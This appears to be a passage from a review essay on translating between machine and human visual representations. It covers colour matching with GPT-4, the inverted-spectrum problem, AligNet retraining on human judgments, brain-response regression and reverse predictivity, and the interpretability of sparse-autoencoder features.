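Takahashi and colleagues conclude that fine-grained agreement with people depends critically on linguistic information. Their own discussion suggests caution, because the odd-one-out task encourages people to judge by meaning rather than appearance, which favours models trained on names and captions. People who group a hammer with a saw may be using language they have learned about tools, and a CLIP model may do the same. Their judgements could then match even if their visual representations differ.

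The models also differed in architecture and training images, which the study could not fully control for. A better test of the label-free models would use judgments people made by appearance alone, like those Kim and colleagues collected. If the gap between CLIP and SimCLR shrank with those judgments, much of it would be due to the question people were asked rather than to their vision.

We can also use colour to test how much perceptual structure language can carry. Kawakita and colleagues first showed that people with the same type of colour vision match one another. Participants saw two coloured discs for a quarter of a second and rated how different they looked. The 93 colours made too many pairs for one person to rate, so the researchers pooled ratings from groups of 128 people. Between two groups with typical colour vision, the best-fitting plan matched 51% of colours correctly on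 average, against 1.1% by chance, and the correct colour was among the five most likely for 94%. Two groups of people with red-green colour blindness matched each other about as well (57%). But a typical group and a colour-blind group matched on only 3.8%, even though their distances correlated at 0.66 in the example the researchers describe in detail. Reds and greens look similar to colour-blind people, and this local difference was probably enough to prevent a match.

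*Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (2023), by several of the same researchers, then compared people with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models received each colour as a hex code, the six characters that specify a colour on a web page, rather than as a disc, and rated the pairs on the same scale people had used. The researchers also tried two standard formulas for the distance between colours, one based on amounts of red, green and blue (RGB) and one designed to follow human perception (LAB).

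| Compared with people with typical colour vision | Correlation of distances | Colours matched |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| LAB formula | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB formula | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| People with red-green colour blindness | 0.57 | 7.5% |

LAB distances correlate with the human color arrangement almost as well as GPT-4 does and better than GPT-3.5, but they match individual colors at close to chance, while GPT-4 matches them far more accurately than anything else tested. GPT-4 cannot simply have been computing distances from the hex codes, since neither distance formula reproduces the human arrangement.

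GPT-4's 91.4% is also higher than the 51% between two groups of people, but this doesn't show that GPT-4 resembles people more than people resemble one another. The comparison with GPT-4 averaged everyone's ratings, about 16 people for each pair of colours. The groups of 128 had about two ratings per pair, so noise must have prevented many matches.

GPT-4 had presumably read a great deal of English about colour, and the participants came from an English-speaking region. The prompt also asked for ratings in terms of what people describe, so the answers may not reflect how the model represents colours internally. GPT-3.5, which learned from text, still matched more colours than chance, so language seems to carry some of the human structure. GPT-4's training may have included images, so its much closer match does not show that language alone is enough. CLIP's success with objects does not show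 this either, because CLIP learned from pictures and words.

### When the structure is symmetrical

Suppose two systems each place six hues at equal steps around a circle. Their distances are identical, so the true pairing costs nothing. But we can also turn one circle by a single step, which pairs red with orange, orange with yellow and so on, and that costs nothing either. In general, if some rearrangement $\pi$ leaves every distance in a system unchanged, so that

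$$D_{\pi(i)\pi(j)}=D_{ij}\quad\text{for all } i,j$$

then applying $\pi$ before any assignment gives another assignment with the same cost. The six hues have 12 such rearrangements, six rotations and six reflections, and therefore 12 perfect translations, of which one is right. A search that chose among them at random would match one hue in six on average, no better than guessing.

A low matching rate can therefore mean that two structures differ or that they share a symmetry. The cost helps distinguish these cases because it stays low when the structures share a symmetry. Kawakita and colleagues found that the cost was consistently higher between typical and colour-blind groups than within either kind of group, which suggests a real difference.

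Philosophers know the problem of symmetry from the inverted spectrum. *Inverted Qualia* (Byrne, 2025) describes the usual version, which goes back to John Locke. Ripe tomatoes and strawberries give one person the experiences that grass and cucumbers give everyone else, and vice versa. If the space of colour experiences were symmetrical in the right way, this person would give the same similarity ratings as everyone else. My tomato could then be paired with either their tomato or their grass, and both pairings would fit perfectly, however many ratings were collected.

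### Breaking the tie

Human colour space does not seem to be that symmetrical. Oxford University Press's *The Philosophical Problem of "Inverted Qualia"* notes that people treat pink, unlike light green, as a distinct colour. Someone with red and green exchanged would experience light green on seeing a pink flower, and their responses to pink might reveal the exchange. Dark yellow looks brown, whereas dark blue still looks blue. People can also distinguish more steps of hue between blue and red than between yellow and green, according to *Research Notes* on Byrne's entry. The philosophers Harrison and Hardin used asymmetries like these to argue against the possibility of inversion. A more limited inversion might avoid some of these asymmetries. Exchanging only red and green, for example, would leave yellow and brown unchanged, but the difference between pink and light green would still be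 a problem.

Matching depends on whether the asymmetries are large enough to survive noise in the data, and for the 93 colours they evidently were. The typical groups placed the correct colour among their top five 94% of the time, so most errors went to neighbouring shades rather than to the far side of the circle, where a rotation or reflection would have sent them. The answer could differ if colour were measured another way, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inverted Qualia* warn against assuming that exactly one colour space is the real one.

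The tie also returns if researchers compare hue alone. *Principal bundle geometry of qualia* (Oizumi, Lim and Kanai, 2026) models hue as a circle that the brain's code preserves under rotation, with lightness and saturation as separate dimensions. It treats exact symmetry as an ideal and accepts that real perceptual spaces are markedly asymmetrical. It proposes Gromov-Wasserstein matching as one way to compare these circles between people. The closer the circles are to perfect symmetry, the less the method could show beyond the fact that both are circles. To match individual hues, it would need the uneven relations between hue, lightness and saturation. Kawakita and colleagues make a similar point about adding the other senses, since each further relation leaves fewer ways to pair the items.

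Even a unique match would not settle whether two people have the same experiences. Kawakita and colleagues treat matching structure as necessary for that but not sufficient, and give the language models as their example. Allen, in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, likewise observes that a language model can match human colour judgments without necessarily experiencing colour. Kleiner (2020), in *Mathematical Models of Consciousness*, goes further and denies that "my experience equals yours" has a truth value. A translation map does not depend on this dispute, because it has to return only the code that plays the same part in the other system.

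That is why links to action can help where distances cannot. Suppose both systems use one of the six hues as the sign of ripe fruit, a person by picking it and a machine by giving the output "ripe". We can add a second term to the cost $S(\Gamma)$:

$$S(\Gamma)+\beta\sum_{i,k}c_{ik}\,\Gamma_{ik}$$

Here $c_{ik}$ measures how differently the two systems act on items $i$ and $k$, and $\beta$ sets the weight given to this difference. Fixing one hue reduces the 12 perfect translations to two, the true one and its mirror image. Fixing a second hue, as long as it is not directly opposite the first, leaves only the true one.

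The person with the inverted spectrum also picks ripe strawberries, so we cannot detect the inversion from actions, but we can use actions to pair codes that serve the same function. However, someone must decide which human action corresponds to which machine output, and this supplies part of the information that the test withheld. Many vision models also have few actions that we could use. A classifier's only actions are its labels, which came from people, and a SimCLR network trained only to match altered views of an image has no labels.

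## Fitting a map to human judgments and brain responses

Researchers usually know which photograph produced each code, but matching codes by distance alone doesn't use this information. With it, they can fit a map directly, adjusting it until the machine's codes predict people's choices or neurons' responses. They can also retrain the model until its codes resemble human ones.

Researchers often use "alignment" for both fitting a map and retraining the model, but the two methods test different things. A fitted map leaves the model unchanged, so its success shows how much of the human pattern the model's representation already contains. Retraining replaces that representation, which is closer to assimilation than translation. If a retrained model agrees with people, we learn that it could acquire the human pattern, but not whether it had the pattern before.

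AligNet, which Muttenthaler and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, involves both.

### Reweighting the teacher

AligNet starts with a teacher, the image network of a SigLIP model, which learned from pictures and captions much as CLIP did. The teacher represents each THINGS photograph as a list of numbers $x$. Muttenthaler and colleagues fit an affine map, $x'=Wx+b$, and predict the odd one out by using the dot products of the mapped lists as similarities.

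Suppose a model has only two features, one for being a mammal and one for background colour. It codes the fox as (0.3, 1), the cat as (0.3, −1) and the starfish as (−0.3, 1). Here the map multiplies the mammal feature by 5 and halves the background feature.

| Pair | Similarity before the map | Similarity after the map |
|---|---|---|
| Fox, cat | −0.91 | 2.0 |
| Fox, starfish | 0.91 | −2.0 |
| Cat, starfish | −1.09 | −2.5 |

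Among a fox, a cat and a starfish, the model's original representations make the cat the odd one out. After the map is applied, the odd one out is the starfish, as it is for most people. The map adds no information about mammals, and it could not have worked if the model had represented the fox and the starfish identically.

With these new similarities, the formula behind the THINGS embedding gives the human answer a probability of 97%. That is too confident if only 70% of people choose the starfish. AligNet therefore fits the map to estimated human probabilities instead of single choices:

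$$\min_{W,b}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s}\sum_{k}p^{*}_{sk}\log\frac{p^{*}_{sk}}{q_{sk}}+\lambda\lVert W-\bar w I\rVert_F^2$$

Here $p^{*}_{sk}$ is the estimated probability that people keep pair $k$ of triplet $s$ together, $q_{sk}$ is the map's probability for the same pair, and $n$ is the number of triplets. The first term is zero when the two probabilities agree for every pair. In the second term, $\bar w$ is the average of the diagonal entries of $W$, and $I$ is the identity matrix. This term penalizes differences between $W$ and $\bar w I$, which multiplies every code by the same constant and so leaves each image's neighbours unchanged. The penalty therefore keeps the map close to one that preserves the teacher's fine distinctions, and it would discourage a reweighting as drastic as the one in the example.

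The mapped teacher correctly predicted 61.7% of the THINGS judgments held out from the fitting, against a noise ceiling of 66.7% in this study. An affine map could therefore recover most of what people share in these judgments from the teacher's representation.

### Retraining the students

THINGS supplied only one photograph per object for this purpose, very little data for retraining a large network. Muttenthaler and colleagues used the mapped teacher to make more. They passed the ImageNet training photographs through it and sorted the resulting codes into clusters. They then drew triplets with two photographs from one cluster and one from another, and recorded the teacher's probability for each pair. Because no person had to judge these triplets, the supply was practically unlimited.

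The students were existing vision models that had learned from labels, from captions or from images alone. Training adjusted each student's weights until its probabilities matched the teacher's, with a penalty for moving the weights far from their original values.

Fitting $W$ and $b$ is translation, although the target is a pattern of human choices because nobody can read the human code itself. If $W$ is invertible, inverting the map recovers the teacher's original code. Labelling the ImageNet triplets applies this translation, including any errors it makes, to new pictures. Training the students is assimilation. The retrained classifier places a lizard near other animals, so studying it would reveal little about why the unmodified classifier placed the lizard near a plant.

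### New judgments at three levels

To test the student models, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected odd-one-out judgments from 473 people. The dataset, called Levels, contains the three kinds of question on which unmodified models had performed unevenly. The table gives the range of scores across models. The last column shows how often one person agreed with the majority of the others.

| The odd one out depends on | Before AligNet | After AligNet | One person and the majority |
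|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Differences within a category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| The boundary between two classes | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

Some models exceed the values in the last column because those values are not a strict ceiling. If each person gives the majority answer 62% of the time, a model that always gave the majority answer would score 100%. The retrained models gave the majority answer on broad categories more often than a typical person did, but they still missed it on about a third of the questions.

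Retraining helped most with broad categories and less with distinctions within a category, where the best score after retraining was 63%, no higher than the best score before. One large classifier already did so well on class boundaries that retraining hardly changed its score.

After retraining, the models' uncertainty also corresponded more closely to how long people took to answer. For each triplet, Muttenthaler and colleagues measured how evenly a model spread its probabilities and compared this with people's response times. For broad categories, the correlation was between −0.01 and 0.18 before retraining and between 0.48 and 0.51 afterwards. Two of Google's general-purpose models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did about as well as or slightly better than the better unmodified vision models on Levels, but worse than the retrained ones. Those two models are no longer current, so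 the comparison may not hold for their successors.

### Gains and losses

The changes also helped with tasks unrelated to odd-one-out judgments. In one test, a classifier trained on one labelled example per class had to classify new images from the student's codes. Retraining improved the score in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. It also raised every model's accuracy, by up to 9.5 percentage points, on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that models tend to get wrong. Retraining improved performance as well when the training and test pictures of a class came from different subgroups, such as different breeds.

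The Max Planck Society's announcement of the results, *Artificial intelligence that mimics human thinking* (2025), reports "no loss in performance" for the models. This claim is too strong, because eight of the 40 combinations did not improve. Retraining tended to draw images of the same everyday category closer together, so it could plausibly hurt performance on a task that depends on distinctions people rarely make.

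The retrained models also became more like one another. This fits Mahner and colleagues' finding that training on human judgments usually makes a model's dimensions more widely shared. However, their agreement is poor evidence that the retrained models would have converged on their own, because they all had the same teacher.

Muttenthaler and colleagues note that human judgments contain contradictions and may vary between cultures, so copying them perfectly may not be desirable. They also acknowledge as a limitation that their models give two images the same similarity whatever else is in view.

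### The same three images in a different setting

*Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser et al., 2026) gives an example with a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. A model with fixed similarities rejects the dog as the odd one out and groups the two vehicles. When the context is a picture of a deer, people reject the canoe, presumably because the deer draws attention to the horse. If a picture of a boat led them to reject the dog, no fixed set of similarities could give both answers, because rejecting the canoe requires the dog and the cart to be the most similar pair, while rejecting the dog requires the canoe and the cart to be.

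Born and colleagues let the context change the comparison. If $\tilde x_i$ is the code for image $i$ after a fixed affine map, scaled to length 1, the similarity of images $i$ and $j$ in context $c$ is

$$s_{ij\mid c}=\tilde x_i^{\top}A_c\,\tilde x_j$$

A small network computes the matrix $A_c$ from the context image. The matrix can strengthen some directions in the representation space and weaken others, so an image of a deer might increase the weight on directions related to animals. Without $A_c$, the formula reduces to an ordinary fixed map.

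The human data came from an earlier experiment in which people saw a query image surrounded by eight others and chose the two most like it. Born and colleagues combined the two chosen images with each of the six rejected ones to make six triplets, with the query as context. The table shows how often each method identified the rejected image in a triplet. Guessing would be right 33% of the time.

| Model | No map | Fixed map | Context-sensitive map |
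|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 53.6% | 59.0% | 65.7% |
| DINOv2 after AligNet | 57.7% | 59.8% | 68.7% |
| SigLIP | 47.1% | 58.2% | 68.2% |
| SigLIP after AligNet | 57.1% | 59.5% | 68.5% |
| ViT classifier | 38.6% | 46.0% | 53.9% |
| ViT classifier after AligNet | 57.9% | 58.5% | 67.2% |

After AligNet retraining on human judgments, a further fixed map added at most 2.5 percentage points, while the context-sensitive map added about 9 more. The retraining evidently did not supply what the context provides.

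But the way the triplets were built probably exaggerates the effect. The correct answer is always the image that someone judged less like the query. A fixed map that was given the query might do well by rejecting whichever image was furthest from the query, but the comparison does not include this method. In the example, it would presumably reject the canoe because a canoe is unlike a deer. Born and colleagues also acknowledge that participants never said the two chosen images resembled each other. The experiment shows that predicting these choices requires the query, but it does not show how much the query changed people's representations of the other images.

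Whether a fixed map is enough for translation depends on where the context acts. If it changes only how people weigh features when they compare images, a fixed map could still give the right code for each image, and the weighting could be applied afterward. The psychologist Robert Nosofsky proposed a model of this kind in 1986. But if the context changes the human code itself, a map from $m(x)$ to $h(x)$ would need the context as a second input, $T(m(x),c)$. We cannot tell these possibilities apart from the choices alone, because the same matrix can be read as a change to the codes or to the comparison.

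A single map may still be good enough when the context hardly varies. But the THINGS judgments average over many third pictures, each of which is also a context, so a map fitted to them predicts something like the average similarity of two objects. That average may differ from the similarity that matters in a particular case.

### Rocks and human dimensions

Researchers can directly ask vision-language models, which accept both images and text, how similar two pictures are. Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, did this with 360 photographs of rocks. The models rated all 64,620 pairs on a scale from 1 to 9, as people had in an earlier study.

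Sanders and colleagues converted each set of ratings into an eight-dimensional map, placing the rocks so that the order of the distances between them matched the order of the ratings as closely as possible. They then rotated each model's map onto the human one and stretched or shrank its axes. Rescaling the axes allows for differences in how much weight a model and a person give the same dimensions.

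OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o closely matched people's judgments of rocks on lightness (a correlation of 0.93), shininess (0.91) and grain size (0.86). It did poorly on whether a rock was reddish or greenish (0.32), where the open model Qwen2.5-VL reached 0.75. On that same dimension, a CLIP-style image network scored 0.09 and a standard classifier 0.01, although both did well on lightness.

When Sanders and colleagues expanded GPT-4o's map from eight dimensions to ten, its match on hue rose from 0.32 to 0.80. Extra dimensions always make a match easier to find, but when the rotation has to fit 360 rocks, two more should help only slightly by chance. The model's ratings probably contained the information about hue, spread across dimensions that the smaller map left out.

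The maps also predicted how people sorted rocks. In a separate experiment, people had learned to put 120 rocks into ten geological categories. Sanders and colleagues used a standard psychological model, in which a rock tends to go into the category whose known examples lie closest to it on the map. The model predicted people's choices better with GPT-4o's map than with the map from human ratings.

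As with GPT-4 and the colours, this does not make the model's perception more human than a person's. Most pairs of rocks had only one or two human ratings, so the human map was noisy, and the model's answers may not reflect how it represents rocks internally. This hardly matters to someone who needs a cheap estimate of human judgments, but the translation is between two sets of answers rather than the internal representations behind them.

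### From model units to neurons

With brain recordings, the human or animal side of the comparison is a table of responses. Researchers usually predict these with a ridge regression, which *Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images* (2026) writes as

$$\min_{W}\ \lVert Y-XW\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert W\rVert^2$$

Here $X$ holds the model's activations and $Y$ the brain's responses. Each column of $W$ contains the weights for predicting one neuron or fMRI measurement as a weighted sum of model units, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty on large weights.

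In their comparison of 162 models, Mahner and colleagues divided the photographs into five parts. They fitted the weights on four parts, predicted the macaques' responses to the fifth, and repeated this until each part had been used for testing. Within each training set, they tried 20 values of $\lambda$ and kept the best. The score for a neuron is the correlation between its predicted and actual responses to the test images.

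A neuron's response to the same image varies between viewings, and no model of the image can predict this variation. To estimate it, the experimenters showed the monkeys 100 images about 30 times each. A neuron has a high split-half reliability if its average responses over half of the repeats are similar to its averages over the other half. Mahner and colleagues dropped recording sites with a reliability of 0.3 or less, which left 157 sites in one monkey and 141 in the other.

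The median noise ceilings were 0.71 and 0.83. A correlation of 0.6 would therefore be about 85% of the achievable score in the first monkey, but only 72% in the second. Other researchers report corrected explained variance, which for a raw correlation $r$ is

$$100\times\left(\frac{r}{\sqrt{\rho_1\rho_2}}\right)^2$$

where $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ are the reliabilities of the two sets of responses. A network gives the same activations every time, so its reliability is 1. If the neuron's is 0.81, a raw correlation of 0.6 becomes 0.67 after the correction, or 44% of the explainable variance.

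This ceiling measures how consistently a neuron responds to repeats of the same image. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) instead proposes that a model should match a brain as well as individuals' brains match one another, a standard like that of Thobani and colleagues. The paper adds that the model must also match behaviour.

Even a score close to the ceiling doesn't show that the model and the brain process images alike. In *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception*, Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues (2026) predicted eight people's fMRI responses to 906 photographs. They used language models trained only on text and gave them a short description of each photograph. The participants never saw the descriptions. In areas that respond selectively to faces, bodies and places, the best descriptions predicted responses only marginally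 worse than the best vision models did. A sentence such as "a train travels through a rural area" identifies the kind of scene, which may be much of what these areas register, but it doesn't describe edges or textures.

*Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity* reports that a network's category-selective units, such as those that respond mainly to faces, are neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting responses in the brain's category-selective areas. The regression can also predict these responses from weighted sums of other units.

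*Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) therefore limits how many model units the regression may use to predict neural responses, with limits ranging from 5 to 1,000. In the second visual area, V2, models differed mainly in how well their few best units predicted responses, and they gained about equally from each additional unit. Two models with similar overall scores can thus differ in how directly their units correspond to the neurons' responses.

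### Predicting the model from the brain

In all these tests the model predicts the brain. In a 2026 *Nature Machine Intelligence* study, Sabine Muzellec and Kohitij Kar reversed the regression, predicting each model unit from recorded neurons. They call the result reverse predictivity. According to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), they used 1,320 images of ten kinds of object, such as bears, chairs and faces, against various backgrounds, and another 300 of the same objects as drawings, outlines and other renderings. The models predicted the neurons fairly well, but the neurons predicted many of the models' units less well.

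For example, if a network has 100 independent features, one per unit, and a brain encodes 20 of them and nothing else, the network predicts every neuron perfectly, because the regression can give the other 80 features zero weight. The neurons predict 20 units perfectly and the other 80 not at all, so the average reverse score is 20%.

The missing features may be encoded in the millions of neurons that researchers did not record, since they record from a few hundred at most. Muzellec and Kar's comparison of two monkeys partly answers this objection. Neurons in one brain predicted neurons in the other without the same asymmetry, although the recordings were just as incomplete. A small sample alone would have made the other monkey's neurons hard to predict as well. The comparison may still favour the monkeys if the researchers kept only the most reliable recording sites, as is usual. Those sites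 may also be the easiest to predict, and the average over model units was not filtered in this way.

The units that could be predicted from brain responses were also better at predicting human behaviour. Because behaviour is a separate source of evidence, this makes it less likely that the asymmetry is only a by-product of the recordings. It also suggests that translation should rely more on the units for which prediction works in both directions. It doesn't show that the remaining units are useless to the model or misrepresent the image.

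To combine the two directions, Muzellec and Kar use an index that depends heavily on the lower score. If $F$ is the forward and $R$ the reverse explained variance,

$$\text{index}=\frac{2FR}{F+R}$$

For example, scores of 50% and 20% give an index of 28.6%, below their ordinary average of 35%. If $R$ is 20%, the index stays below 40% however high the forward score is, so a model cannot make up for having features the brain lacks by predicting neurons' responses better.

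### An attempt to improve both directions

In August 2026, Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, tried to reduce the asymmetry by changing how a network spreads its activity. If we order the directions in a representation space by how much the codes vary along them, the variance often falls roughly as

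$$\lambda_i\propto i^{-\alpha}$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the share of variance along the $i$-th direction. With $\alpha=1$, roughly the value reported for visual cortex, the tenth direction has a tenth of the variance of the first. With $\alpha=0.5$ it has about a third. A larger $\alpha$ therefore concentrates the code in fewer directions.

Kostousov and colleagues trained SimCLR networks on 100 images from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, adding a penalty whenever $\alpha$ in one layer departed from a chosen target. They used no brain data in training. Afterwards they compared that layer with responses to 3,200 images recorded at 168 sites in the macaque inferior temporal cortex.

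In the networks with the largest $\alpha$, reverse predictivity rose from 12% to 29%, and the combined index rose from about 20% to 31%. The two directions became more balanced, but forward predictivity seems to have fallen by about half, a loss that Kostousov and colleagues describe as modest. An index of 20% with a reverse score of 12% implies a forward score of about 60%, although rounding makes that figure uncertain. An index of 31% with a reverse score of 29% implies a forward score of about 33%.

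A lower-dimensional code is also easier to predict simply because there is less to predict. A network that registered only the overall brightness of an image would be a poor model of vision, but its reverse score would be near 100% if the recorded neurons encoded brightness. The penalty reduced the effective number of dimensions, so some of the gain may have come from the network discarding distinctions between images rather than learning the ones the brain makes. The index also kept rising after $\alpha$ passed the value found in visual cortex, which suggests that the rise was not due to resemblance to the cortex.

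The result is most encouraging for the fifth of units that brain responses predicted best. For these units, the forward and reverse scores were about equal at intermediate values of $\alpha$, but at the highest values the forward score dropped to 37% while the reverse score reached 45%. The study covers one architecture, one layer and one set of recordings.

The animal's task affects the scores too. *Task-Driven Recurrent Demands Reduce ANN Alignment with Primate IT* reports that networks predicted the responses of monkeys' neurons less well when the animals were doing a recognition task than when they only looked at images. The drop was larger for responses 170 to 200 milliseconds after the image appeared, when signals may already have travelled back down the visual pathway, than for those at 70 to 100 milliseconds. Context is therefore a problem for fitting a fixed map to neural data as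 well as to similarity judgments.

### More accurate models and the visual cortex

In the 2010s, networks that recognised objects more accurately also tended to predict responses in the inferior temporal cortex better. Many researchers took this as a sign that object recognition had shaped this part of the brain, and expected more accurate networks to be better models of it.

Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, found that the relationship between ImageNet accuracy and the prediction of neural responses had reversed. On three sets of recordings from Brain-Score, a public benchmark, the most accurate networks predicted neural responses less well than some less accurate ones. They found the same pattern when they tested 135 networks on new recordings from two monkeys. Networks trained without labels, on more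 data or against adversarial attacks showed the same trade-off.

The new recordings mapped which parts of an image made each neuron respond. The neurons responded strongly to faces, other objects and things associated with faces, but the best-fitting units in one of the most accurate networks responded strongly to the background. These maps are detailed but limited, because each monkey saw only 14 images and the electrodes were in regions chosen for their response to faces. The Brain-Score results make it less likely that the decline was specific to those images.

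Later studies agree that higher accuracy no longer brings a better match with neural responses, but they do not all find that the match is getting worse. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024) varied the size of networks and their training sets. The match with neurons levelled off, while the match with behaviour kept improving alongside accuracy. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) reported a plateau across three benchmarks of perception and neural responses, with a decline in some cases.

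The choice of measure explains some of the disagreement. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compares the category decisions decoded from a network and from a monkey's brain, image by image, instead of predicting individual neurons. Among 43 networks trained on ImageNet, more accurate networks were clearly less similar to monkeys on this measure. A regression can give a higher similarity score because it may find the brain's features in a network even when they have little weight in the network's own decisions.

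A plateau is therefore well supported, while the evidence for a general decline is mixed. In Mahner and colleagues' 2026 results, the models that best predicted macaque neurons had widely shared dimensions but were not especially accurate on ImageNet, which also fits a plateau. ImageNet is an old benchmark, and most of the networks in these studies are much smaller than current commercial systems, whose internal activations outside researchers usually cannot read.

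The trade-off is avoidable. In 2023 Linsley and colleagues retrained six networks with a method called the neural harmonizer. It penalises a network when the parts of an image that most affect its answer differ from the parts that people marked as important in an online game covering 200,000 images. The retrained networks predicted the monkeys' neurons significantly better than any of the others, although the retraining used no neural data. Like AligNet, the neural harmonizer is a form of assimilation. It shows that human behaviour can supply what training for accuracy leaves out, but it does not make the original networks any easier to translate.

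## Putting machine features into words and teaching them to people

A fitted map can predict people's choices without revealing which features the model detects. A doctor who wants to know why a network flagged a scan needs a description of the features it used, or enough practice to see them herself. This requires methods for finding and naming a network's features, and for teaching people the ones that no existing concept fits.

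### Finding features and naming them

One method, called concept activation vectors, starts from a concept that people already have. The AI researcher Been Kim and others developed it, and *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (Räz, 2023) explains how it works. To look for "striped" in a network, a researcher collects a set of photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs, passes both through the network, and finds the flat boundary that best separates their codes in one layer. The concept vector is the direction at right angles to that boundary. If it points roughly the same way as the direction for "zebra", stripes count towards the network's answer of "zebra".

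The method can test any concept for which someone can collect examples, but it can't reveal a feature that nobody has thought of. Sparse autoencoders work from the network's side. Many units respond to several unrelated things, probably because features overlap in superposition. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that learns to rewrite each code $x$ as a sum of a few items from a long list:

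$$x\approx \sum_{k=1}^{K} z_k\,d_k+b,\qquad\text{with only a few } z_k \text{ above zero}$$

Here $d_k$ is a direction in the representation space, $z_k$ is how strongly feature $k$ is active and $b$ is a constant. Training adjusts the list so that the sums reproduce the original codes as closely as possible. The code for a patch of a fox's ear might become 0.8 times a "fur" direction plus 0.5 times a "pointed tip" direction, with every other feature at zero.

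In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on six vision models, using about 1.28 million ImageNet photographs. Most of the models represented each image patch as a code of 768 numbers, which the autoencoder described with at most 38 of its 7,680 features. These descriptions reproduced between 71% and 90% of the variation in each model's codes.

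The list also depends partly on chance. When Colin and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on each model from a different random start, 84% of the features for DINOv2 had a reasonably close counterpart in the second list, but only 50% of those for CLIP did. A feature that appears in only one run may come from the method rather than the model.

Sparse autoencoders need a network's activations, so they can't be used on people's similarity judgments. *Similarity-Based Representation Factorization for Revealing Interpretable Dimensions in Representational Data* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs only a table of similarities between items. As in the THINGS embedding, each item gets a short list of non-negative numbers, but here the numbers are chosen so that the dot product of two items' lists reproduces their similarity in the table. The method found stable dimensions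 in human judgments, brain recordings and CLIP's codes, so researchers can describe human and machine representations in the same format.

Of these methods, only concept vectors produce features that already have names. People usually name a feature by looking at the images that activate it most. Because each model has thousands of features, researchers have automated this step. Colin and colleagues describe one system, CLIP-Dissect, which labels each unit with the best match from a large vocabulary, as measured by CLIP. Another approach, first used on language models, has GPT-4 write an explanation of a unit and then scores the explanation by how well it predicts the unit's activity on new inputs.

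### A label that fits only the strongest images

Räz warns that a network may register "a shiny tube with horizontal bars" where people see a plane. Suppose the images that activate a feature most strongly all show airliners, so someone labels it "aeroplane". The table gives invented values for that feature on six pictures.

| Picture | Feature's value | Aeroplane? | Shiny tube with bars? |
|---|---|---|---|
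| Airliner on a runway | 9 | Yes | Yes |
| Airliner at a gate | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| Polished railway carriage | 6 | No | Yes |
| Ribbed steel duct | 5 | No | Yes |
| Canvas biplane | 1 | Yes | No |
| White glider from below | 1 | Yes | No |

The label fits the two pictures where the feature is strongest. Across all six, though, the feature is slightly weaker on average for aircraft (4.75) than for the other two objects (5.5). The mistake could go unnoticed in an ordinary photo collection, where most shiny tubes with bars may well be airliners.

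An automatic labeller can make the same mistake if it uses only the top images. A limited vocabulary makes the mistake more likely, since a program that has labels for "aeroplane" and "train" but not "shiny tube" will choose whichever of the two wrong labels fits better. Testing how well a label predicts responses to new pictures is a better check, provided that those pictures include objects that distinguish the label from the alternatives.

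### Which models have features that people understand

In May 2026 Colin and colleagues reported how well people understand the features of six vision models. Two had learned from labels. The other four were foundation models, which are general-purpose starting points for many tasks. Of these, DINOv2 and DINOv3 were trained on images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP were trained on images with text.

Earlier studies had shown people images that activated a unit strongly and images that activated it weakly, then asked which of two new images belonged with the strong ones. Colin and colleagues tested this format by replacing the strong examples with uninformative ones. People should then have scored 50%, the chance level, but they scored 60.0% for one model and 53.6% for another, presumably by ruling out whatever resembled the weak examples. The format therefore overstated people's understanding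 by different amounts for different models.

The new study no longer asked participants to choose between two images. It showed them nine images that strongly activated a feature, heatmaps of where the feature was active in each, and a synthetic image made to activate it as much as possible. In one task, participants clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph. In the other, they described the feature in a sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Colin and colleagues recruited about 440 people online and analysed some 13,400 responses from the 377 who passed their checks.

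To score a click, let $p$ be the share of the picture's pixels that are less active than the clicked one, and $p_\mu$ the share that are below average. The score is

$$s=\begin{cases}0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p<p_\mu\\[2ex] 0.5+0.5\,\dfrac{p-p_\mu}{1-p_\mu} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A click on a spot of average activity scores 0.5, shown as 50 in the table, and a click on the most active spot scores close to 100. For the descriptions, "fit" is the CLIP similarity between the sentence and the active parts of the nine images. Mismatched pairs would average 0.19. "Agreement" is how similar different people's sentences were.

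| | Small label-trained | Label-trained | DINOv2 | DINOv3 | CLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 80.3 | 86.0 | 71.0 | 79.6 | 79.7 | 71.4 |
| Fit | 0.274 | 0.273 | 0.259 | 0.260 | 0.266 | 0.253 |
| Agreement | 0.493 | 0.519 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.440 | 0.443 |
| Confidence | 3.43 | 3.61 | 3.68 | 3.41 | 3.51 | 3.38 |

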